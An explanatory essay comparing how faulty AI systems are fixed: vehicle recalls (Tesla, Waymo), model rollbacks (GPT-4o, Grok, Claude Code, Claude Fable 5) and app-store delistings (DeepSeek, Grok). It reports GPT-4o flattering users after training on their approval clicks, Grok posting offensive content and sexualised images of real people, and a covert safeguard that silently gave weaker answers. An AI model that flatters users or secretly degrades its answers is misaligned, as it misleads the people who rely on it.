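Either the company or NHTSA investigators may find the defect that leads to a recall. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot in 2021 and then upgraded it to an engineering analysis, in which staff studied crashes, tested vehicles and examined how drivers used the system. After discussions with the agency, Tesla filed a defect report on 12 December 2023, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). If a company refuses to act, NHTSA can order a recall, but most cases end as this one did, with the company filing its own report.

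A recall report identifies the affected vehicles, the defect and the planned remedy. Tesla's report covered every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised several changes to keep drivers attentive.

A company can file a recall before it has a finished repair. Waymo recalled its software in spring 2026 because its cars could drive into floodwater on faster roads. At the time, it had only an interim measure, which kept the cars away from those roads in bad weather. NHTSA then required an amended report describing the final remedy.

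Next, the company writes to the owners. Tesla began doing so on 10 February 2024, 60 days after filing. The letter matters less for an over-the-air update than for a faulty brake, since the owner doesn't have to visit a workshop.

The company then reports each quarter how many vehicles it has repaired. By late July 2024 Tesla had updated 1,917,593 of 2,031,220 cars, or 94%. By January 2026 it had updated 98.8%, leaving 23,728 cars without the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In another recall, Tesla had replaced an incorrect driver's air bag in only 147 of 194 cars, or 76%, by the same date (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026)). That recall is a small sample, but one would expect a lower rate when a repair needs an appointment.

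### Checking Tesla's remedy

A recall's completion rate measures how many vehicles have installed the update, but an installed update may not work. NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether a company's remedy was adequate. It opened one into the Autopilot recall in April 2024, according to its *RQ24009 Open Resume*.

By then NHTSA knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This number alone proves little, because two million cars will have some crashes even with an excellent remedy. NHTSA's own tests are more worrying, because with the camera obscured, testers could find no difference between the old and new software in when the driver warnings began.

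Tesla had also made part of the remedy optional. Drivers had to switch it on and could later switch it off, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024). A car would still count as repaired if its driver never switched the option on. The 98.8% completion rate in 2026 therefore does not show how many drivers have the full protection, and it cannot resolve the query. The equivalent mistake for an AI model would be to count every user who received a new safeguard as protected, including those who had turned it off.

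### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recalls are simpler to carry out because it owns every affected car. It knows which software each one uses and has no other owners to notify. Even so, several of its repairs did not stop the behaviour that led to the recall.

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out, a signal that children may be crossing. The feature had not caused this problem before the new release.

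The first known case occurred on 22 September, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo decided on a repair on 30 October and sent it to all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

The repair reached the last car 18 days after the decision, whereas OpenAI rolled back its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. Waymo tested the update, then released it in stages. This caution was reasonable because a bad update to a car could kill someone, but unrepaired cars kept encountering school buses in the meantime. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, which would have protected children without waiting for new software.

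Waymo decided to conduct a recall on 2 December, 15 days after it had finished the repair. The recall therefore could not make the cars any safer, but it required the company to put the fault, the dates and the number of cars on public record, which made it easier for others to check the remedy.

Austin's schools were already checking for Waymo cars that illegally passed school buses. They documented 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to assure it about the software updates (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had the update yet, because Waymo was still sending it out. Waymo believed the new software performed better than human drivers around school buses, and NHTSA gave the company until 20 January to supply more details, according to Axios' *Waymo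 agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

That explanation does not work for January 2026, when every car had been running the update for almost two months. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus. The district reported another incident two days later, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board was still investigating the probable cause.

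Waymo may well have repaired the specific software error described in its recall, but any car that passes a stopped school bus endangers children, whatever the cause. NHTSA's request for information covered every case of passing a bus while its stop arm was out, which would include those caused by a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving, introduced what it called operational mitigations, and lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It was the company's sixth recall, according to The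 Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

This time Waymo had paused freeway driving before it had a fix. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo started installing it on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the cars on 29 June.

Waymo's cars again entered closed freeway lanes, eight times between 1 October and 6 November. The company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, but three days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to the recall notice cited in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). A Waymo car also tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

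The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because cars had kept entering construction zones despite the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). If the three cars in the recall notice are the same three that the DMV cited, the department acted two days after the incident. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the DMV's case to 5 November, which would make the gap six days. Both intervals are much shorter than the 22 days in the Cruise case.

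On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had solved one problem with software and was still working on the other, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). To address the closed-lane problem, Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways.

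| Recall | Cars | First known event | Repair | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | Complete after 56 days | Cars passed buses on 12 and 14 January 2026 |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | Complete after 79 days | 11 entries into closed lanes in October and November |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | October 2026 | Update on 6 November, then no freeway driving | Three entries after the update |

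The later events show that a company's tests before release can miss situations that its cars will soon meet on the road. The updates may still have helped. Waymo's fleet grew during the year, and entries per mile may have fallen.

### What the permit adds to the recall

The two tracks differ most in who decides that the cars are safe enough to return. In June Waymo decided this itself, because NHTSA does not have to approve a remedy before a company uses it. Under the November order, Waymo must show the DMV that its corrective action works. Potter says it must show that the software can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. If Waymo's evidence is weak, its cars stay off the freeway, whereas under a recall they can return while NHTSA is still asking questions.

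A permit also allows a faster response in an emergency, because the DMV can stop the cars before anyone understands the fault. The recall rules are designed for defects that the company has already identified. The fleet can keep driving until then, and usually until the update arrives, unless the company voluntarily limits it.

A recall applies in every state and to every affected car, including two million Teslas that no driverless permit covers, while the California DMV's orders apply only within the state. Cruise and Waymo both stopped the same operations elsewhere after California acted, but neither order required them to. A recall also repairs the fleet's software, which a suspension does not do.

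California's two orders also differed in scope. The DMV stopped Cruise's whole driverless service but left Waymo free to drive on ordinary streets. A narrow restriction suits a fault that appears in one kind of place, and because it attaches to the company's permit, it still applies when Waymo releases a new software version. Suspending the whole service could put some passengers in more dangerous cars, since Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure comes from the company and covers its service as a whole, so it does little to justify driving through construction zones, but it is a reasonable argument against a full suspension.

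## Rollback by the company that runs the model

A company that runs a chatbot can usually replace a harmful version much faster than Waymo could repair its cars, and without asking a regulator. But first someone at the company has to notice the harm and want to act.

### How a rollback works

A company that plans for rollbacks keeps the weights, system prompts and settings of earlier versions. Users' requests go to a router, a program that passes each one to a server running a particular version. To roll back, engineers load the earlier version onto servers and change the router's rules to send new requests there. They usually move a small share of requests first, check for errors and then move the rest.

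Companies often release new versions gradually. If a version would cause 1,000 harmful outputs in 10 million daily uses, it causes about 10 a day while only 1% of requests go to it. But 10 harmful outputs among 100,000 are hard to notice, so a gradual release can delay detection.

OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, even though it still had that version. In a large service, much of such a delay probably comes from limited capacity. Each server has to finish the answers it is writing, unload one model and load another, whose weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes. If a company can spare 5% of its servers at a time, and each batch takes an hour to switch and test, the whole change takes 20 hours. The company could switch in minutes if it kept the old version running on a second set of servers, but it would pay for expensive hardware that mostly sat idle.

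The old version also has to work with everything engineers have changed since its release. If the app now relies on a tool that the old version was not trained to use, the rollback can cause new faults.

A repair takes longer still when a model runs in several places. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic was running Claude on three hardware platforms, and the faults at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ (2025). Anthropic fixed one of the bugs, in the routing, on 4 September, but the fix was not complete on Google's cloud service until 16 September or on Amazon's until 18 September, according to the developer site FAUN.dev. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), although some of Amazon's customers may still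 have been waiting for the fix.

### Prompt patches and fixed versions

OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt as a stopgap against the model's flattery. Editing a prompt is faster than a rollback because the same weights stay on the servers. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that a prompt alone could not easily undo the flattery because training had embedded it in the weights (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI also replaced the version, which is consistent with his explanation.

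A prompt patch may be the only quick option when previous versions share the fault, as a more harmless case shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often over several generations, and traces the habit to small incentives in training. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added a line to the prompt of Codex, its coding app, telling the model never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant (Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*). Rolling back one version would not have helped, since the previous versions had the habit too. OpenAI had already retired GPT-5, which came before the habit, from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

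Business customers can avoid unexpected updates by specifying a dated version of the model in their software. A program set to use the March version will not receive a bad April update. But if the March version turns out to be harmful, the program will keep using it until the customer changes the setting or the developer switches that version off.

Changing the setting can take some work. On 31 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.4 from Codex a month later for users signed in through ChatGPT. It told them to update saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks before then, according to *Белешке о издању*, a Serbian-language page of its release notes. In an emergency, customers would not have a month. The developer could redirect their requests to another version, as OpenAI did with existing ChatGPT conversations when it retired GPT-5.1, but a business would then be running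 a model it had never tested.

### Why OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o

The GPT-4o episode lasted about five days, from 24 to 29 April 2025. The rollback took one of those days, so an instant rollback would have shortened the episode by only about a fifth. The prompt edit was in place for about the last day and a half and mattered most for paying users, because OpenAI restored the old version for free users first.

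Many people probably received the flattering answers in that time, since 500 million used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The best chance to protect them came before the release, when OpenAI had several kinds of checks in place:

- Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding, and also tested its behaviour.
- Staff with experience in designing model behaviour talked to the new version at length.
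- Safety evaluations looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model.
- In an A/B test, a small group of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users.

The offline evaluations looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The safety evaluations were unlikely to catch it either, because the person who might be harmed was the user. OpenAI did test for problems such as deception, but mostly to track progress over time, and a poor result would not directly block a launch.

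Users seemed to like the new version in the A/B test, but this was weaker evidence than it looked because the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of clicks to the model's training. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their clicks makes the model more flattering, and testing with their clicks then gives that model a good score.

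Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

The update also combined several changes, including the new reward signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic, so testing them separately was not enough. Because the changes were combined, OpenAI could not remove only the sycophancy from the trained weights, and the rollback presumably also undid the update's improvements in science and maths.

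After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when quantitative results were good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce small updates. It had not actively publicised the update it rolled back because it expected the effect to be subtle, so some users may have noticed a change in ChatGPT without knowing it had been updated.

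The later evidence on these promises is mixed. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, so the company did not have to wait for complaints. But in October 2026 it updated GPT-6 for free users to reduce flattery, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. GPT-6's flattery may have been much milder than GPT-4o's, but the tests had evidently not eliminated it.

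### Grok's faulty instructions

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

In July, the "MechaHitler" posts followed another change to Grok's instructions. xAI said that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had restored instructions it no longer intended to use (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). These instructions affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. After 16 hours xAI disabled the chatbot on X, then removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt. Dataconomy reported that Grok's account stayed frozen from Tuesday to Saturday.

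OpenAI had kept ChatGPT running while it switched versions. xAI instead stopped its Grok chatbot on X and then repaired it, which was reasonable because Grok's replies there were public and each one could reach many people. As a result, X users could not use Grok there for four days.

The fault may have been in use for longer than 16 hours. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI had already told Grok over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If this instruction contributed to the posts, part of the fault was in use at least a day before the update that xAI blamed. Elon Musk also attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". Deleting a few instructions might not fix that, because it would also involve how the model responds to manipulation.

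A published prompt also does not prove much about the running system. Outsiders can object to a bad instruction in it, but they cannot confirm that the company uses the published text or that the system receives no other instructions. In July, a change elsewhere in the code caused the trouble by reactivating old instructions, which someone who read only the official prompt could have missed.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

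Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a hidden safeguard against helping other people build the most advanced language models. If a user asked for help with, for example, the infrastructure for training a large model, Fable 5 could give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Restricted questions about biology or cybersecurity, by contrast, went to a less powerful model, and the user saw a notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed the hidden safeguard in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety.

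Anthropic could weaken the answers in several ways, including altering the prompt and using steering vectors, which change the model's internal calculations as it writes, according to the system card passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Two people who both selected Fable 5 could therefore be using different model versions without one of them knowing.

The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected to losing access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Some AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic also objected.

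Anthropic apologised on 10 June, the day after the launch. It kept the restriction, but flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and businesses using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover fewer requests and so block fewer harmless ones. Anthropic had chosen a hidden safeguard to release the model quickly. When it reversed the decision, it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the system.

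That is an advantage of hidden safeguards, but they also make faults harder to find. A programmer who receives a deliberately poor answer may blame their own question or code and never report a problem. If the safeguard flags the wrong requests, Anthropic may have to discover this without reports from the people affected.

### Smaller reversals

Most other reversals by these and other companies have involved settings, prompts or product features. In July 2026 Meta removed an AI feature from Instagram after complaints about privacy (Lacsina, *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*). It was one of several AI features that large technology companies withdrew within days of launch that summer, according to Stan's *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (2026).

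OpenAI's release notes for 2026 list no return to earlier model weights, but companies do not have to announce every rollback. The notes do list a reversed setting. In January, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned in two modes and unintentionally did the same in a third, called Extended. It corrected the Extended setting on 4 February. Anthropic took between 4 and 34 days to reverse or repair its changes to Claude Code that spring.

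| Change | Time from release to reversal | How the company found the problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 5 days | User feedback and internal signals |
| o4-mini update, June 2025 | Less than a week | Automated monitoring |
| Grok's instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours, by xAI's account | xAI did not specify |
| GPT-5.2 Extended reasoning time, January 2026 | 25 days | OpenAI did not specify |
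| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, March 2026 | 34 days | User complaints |
| Claude Code's bug that discarded reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | User reports and an investigation |
| Claude Code's limit on answer length, April 2026 | 4 days | Broader tests |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | 1 day until the announcement | Public criticism |

The Claude Code cases show how a fault can last for weeks on a company's own servers. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent, and Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews. It appeared only after a user left a session idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

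The lower reasoning effort lasted longest, 34 days, because Anthropic spent most of that time deciding whether to reverse it. The company had lowered the effort on purpose, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to see and change. Most users kept the default, and Anthropic restored the old one only after more complaints.

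Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same build of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to test changes that might make the model less capable more broadly, release them gradually and add "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users. These measures should help, but a gradual release again gives different users different versions at the same time, so the company has to record which version each user had to make sense of complaints.

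### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Removing a model version can also hurt people who depend on it. In August 2025, OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's personality. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying users.

OpenAI had some warning that people would miss a familiar version. In its account of the sycophancy episode three months earlier, it had written that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. People who have confided in one version for months may prefer it to a successor that is better at maths.

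On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then its newer model GPT-5.2 had become the most popular choice, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). GPT-4o remained available through the API, so businesses could keep offering it in their own products. OpenAI gave longer notice for two later retirements from ChatGPT, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

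Long notice is sensible before retiring an old model that works, but a company cannot leave a dangerous one in use for 90 days to let people adjust. It also cannot rely on users to agree that a version is harmful, because some may like the behaviour that harms them. The users who tried the flattering update before its release liked it. When a company removes such a version quickly, it can at least let people keep their conversations and explain what has changed.

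Grok's return to X is a more useful example than GPT-4o's return in August for considering how a harmful version should come back, because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify ChatGPT, not because of a safety fault. xAI decided for itself that Grok was ready to return, and no outside body had to approve the repairs.

### Who can start a rollback

Only the company that runs a model can roll it back. Users can complain and journalists can publish the model's bad answers, but neither can change the router's rules. A government can sometimes force a model offline, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but that remedy is different and has its own procedure.

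The company also holds most of the evidence. It can compare millions of conversations from before and after an update, while each user sees only their own. This is a good reason to give it the power to act, because it can find a fault that no outsider could prove and roll back the update the same day. But it can also ignore a fault that outsiders suspect, because they lack the evidence to prove it.

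The company's commercial interests may favour either removing a version or keeping it. Bad publicity and angry customers are reasons to remove it quickly, and Anthropic backed down over Fable 5 in a day. But a flattering model may keep people using the product, and a model that reasons more briefly usually costs less to run.

After a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI deactivated one model and continued to offer another. Its publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the attack, and an unreleased model also played a key role, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and kept Sol available. As of November 2026, it planned to retire Sol from ChatGPT in late December. There may be a good safety reason for the difference, for instance if the public version of Sol had safeguards that were missing in the incident. But deactivating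 the unreleased model was also much less disruptive, because no customers depended on it.

User complaints reveal some harms more reliably than others. Programmers soon complain when a coding assistant becomes forgetful, because they want it to work. A user who obtains instructions for a weapon has no reason to report the model, and the eventual victims never see the conversation. A person whose delusions a chatbot encourages may rate it highly. To find harms like these, a company has to check its models itself, as OpenAI did with the automated monitoring that caught the o4-mini update.

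### What companies have promised

The largest AI developers have published safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks focus mainly on what happens before a release. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous abilities, and its Astra model reached that level for cybersecurity in September 2026. The level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release a further version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*), so there was no public version of it to withdraw.

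The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework similarly calls for a safety review before an external launch if a model reaches certain dangerous capability levels. Such reviews can prevent harm, but a model can pass a company's checks and still have to be withdrawn, as happened with GPT-4o.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to withdraw any deployed model that became too capable for its existing safeguards, if interim measures could not protect it adequately, and to offer a less capable model instead. The policy clearly stated that the stronger model could return once the required safeguards were ready, though Anthropic itself would decide whether they were. The rule was limited to dangerous capabilities, so it would not have covered a model that flattered people.

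In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a related commitment, to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. That argument has some force for training, because a careful company could lose its lead during a long pause, but it is much weaker for a rollback to last month's version, which may lead to a few days of complaints and the loss of some customers.

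To make a useful promise about its deployed models, a company would specify who can order a rollback at any hour and how soon it must be complete. The company would also commit to keeping a tested earlier version ready and to publishing the evidence behind any decision to bring back a withdrawn version.

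## Removal from app stores, model hosts and cloud platforms

If a company does not roll back a harmful version itself, the businesses that distribute its product can pressure it. Apple and Google run the two largest stores for phone apps. Model hosts such as Hugging Face offer model weights for download, and cloud platforms let business customers run a model over the internet. Any of them can stop offering a product without waiting for a regulator.

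### What delisting reaches

Delisting a chatbot app stops new downloads but leaves installed copies working. The chatbot's website usually keeps working too, as do other companies' programs that call the model through the API. Google can disable installed Android apps that it considers malware, but an ordinary removal does not do this.

Delisting alone therefore reduces use slowly. Suppose an app has a million users, and each month 4% of them leave and are replaced by new ones. If the stores delist the app and nobody new joins through the website, 960,000 people still use it after one month and about 613,000 after a year. A rollback on the company's servers could protect all the app's users within a day or so. Delisting does more good when an app is new and most of its eventual users have not yet downloaded it.

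Removal from an app store can also hinder a repair if the fix requires a new version of the app, because the company needs the store to distribute that version. The company can make changes on its own servers without the store.

Removal from a model host has a similar limit, since it does not affect weights that people have already downloaded. A cloud platform has more control because its customers' programs lose access to the model when the platform switches it off, though the customers may be able to buy access to the same model elsewhere.

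### Rules, notices and appeals

An app store can remove an app under its own rules. Google Play bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank, according to 9to5Mac. Stores also review updates, so they can refuse a new version of an app without removing the old one. Developers can appeal to Apple's App Review Board or through Google's appeals process.

Courts and regulators can also ask for a removal. In the European Union, they have two main routes under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out the duties of online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and the platform must review the notice and decide what to do. Article 9 covers orders from courts and other authorities. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* explains that a notice does not compel removal, whereas an order is binding,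 though the recipient can challenge it.

If a store rejects a notice, the sender can complain to the store under Article 20. A developer has the same right if the store removes its app. Either can then take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21, but that body cannot impose a solution, so an app can remain available for download even after the sender has used both procedures.

Politicians, journalists and campaigners can also ask for a removal. The store has no legal duty to comply, but bad publicity can make it act faster than a formal notice would.

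### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and within days its chatbot app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. Privacy regulators in Europe and Asia soon asked what the company did with users' data, which it stored in China. Their complaints concerned data rather than harmful answers, but because three regulators tried different remedies against the same app, the remedies are easier to compare.

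Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. It also said it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, which it had not been ordered to do.

When the Garante checked on 30 January, the DeepSeek app was gone from both stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. The authority concluded that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their personal data immediately (Garante, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). The order goes much further than a delisting, because a chatbot with user accounts can hardly operate without processing personal data.

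The order telling DeepSeek not to process Italian users' data was still in force a year later (Christakis and Raj, *DeepSeek One Year Later*, 2026). People in Italy seem to have kept using the chatbot, and a different body, the country's competition authority, was improving the service for them. In January 2026 it accepted DeepSeek's promise to show warnings in Italian about false answers to anyone with an Italian internet address (The Star, *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe*, 2026). In April it announced that DeepSeek and two other AI companies had put permanent warnings below their chat windows (Italian Competition Authority, 2026).

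DeepSeek accepted a recommendation from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission to suspend downloads of its app, according to AFP's *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores* (2025). Downloads stopped at 6 pm on Saturday 15 February, The Korea Times (2025) reported. People who already had the app could still use it, and people could also still use DeepSeek on personal computers.

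DeepSeek had about 1.2 million smartphone users in South Korea in the fourth week of January, according to an analysis cited in the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). Nam Seok, who directed the commission's investigations, advised users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information. Though not binding, this advice was the only part of the response that protected existing users.

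On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. It told the company to revise its policies and delete the data, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The app returned on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension began. By then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version, but had accepted only some of the recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission let the company finish the work while the app was available, and closed the case in November 2025.

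Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek on 6 May to remove its app from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that Kamp's office did not fine the company because it could not have enforced a penalty in China.

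On 27 June the office instead sent Article 16 notices to Apple and Google. It argued that the app was illegal content because the EU had not recognised China's data protection as adequate and DeepSeek had not shown that it had other safeguards (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Both stores refused to block the app. At the end of 2025 the office was preparing an Article 20 complaint and considering the Article 21 procedure after that, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025*. Germans could still download the app then, more than six months after the office's request to DeepSeek.

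| | Italy | South Korea | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal step | Questions to DeepSeek, 28 January 2025 | Suspension by agreement, 15 February 2025 | Request to DeepSeek, 6 May 2025 |
| App in local stores | Gone by 29 January | Unavailable for 72 days | Available throughout |
| What stayed reachable | Website, at least for registered users | Website and installed apps | Everything |
| Latest known position | Order in force in January 2026 | App back, case closed in November 2025 | Stores refused, complaint in preparation at the end of 2025 |

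According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's summary, law professor Théodore Christakis argued that the Berlin notices may have named the wrong violation, because users give their data directly to DeepSeek and European guidelines do not count that as a "transfer" to another country. He also thought that Apple and Google should not have to settle a difficult question of privacy law. He preferred an Article 9 order, as a last resort against companies that have no EU office and refuse to cooperate.

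The second criticism seems right to me as a matter of design, and the result supports it, because two stores with good lawyers looked at a disputed legal claim and didn't remove the app. But the commissioner had already tried asking the company, and a fine would have achieved nothing.

 

DeepSeek cooperated much more readily in South Korea than in Europe. Christakis and Raj attribute this partly to the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement and partly to the company's commercial interest in the market. They also found that worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, mostly outside the West. Such fast growth elsewhere gives a company little reason to fear removal from one country's app store.

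### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, some of them children, to show them in bikinis, in underwear or naked. The notes to *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026) cite a New York Times estimate that Grok posted millions of sexualised images on X in days.

By 9 January, X had cut back Grok's image replies for non-paying users, but subscribers could still make the images (*U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026)). This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but did not repair the fault.

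The same day, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X dealt with the violations. They pointed out that the stores' own rules banned such images. They also said inaction would undermine the companies' claims in court that their stores were safer than direct downloads. They added that both companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*.

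Neither store removed X or Grok. Apple had intervened, but the public learned this only in April, when NBC News obtained Apple's reply to the senators. Apple had contacted the teams behind both apps after complaints and news coverage, and asked them for a plan to improve moderation, 9to5Mac reported. It rejected Grok's first update because the changes did not go far enough. After reviewing further submissions, it decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app, according to the passage of the letter in iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. Apple approved a later version of Grok.

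The threat may well have helped, though xAI was also under pressure from several governments at the time. But rejecting an update leaves the existing app in the store, so while Apple and xAI negotiated, anyone could still download the Grok app that Apple had found in breach of its rules. Nobody outside the two companies knew about the finding. By contrast, a medical board would have published a formal sanction, and Waymo had to disclose its school bus fault publicly.

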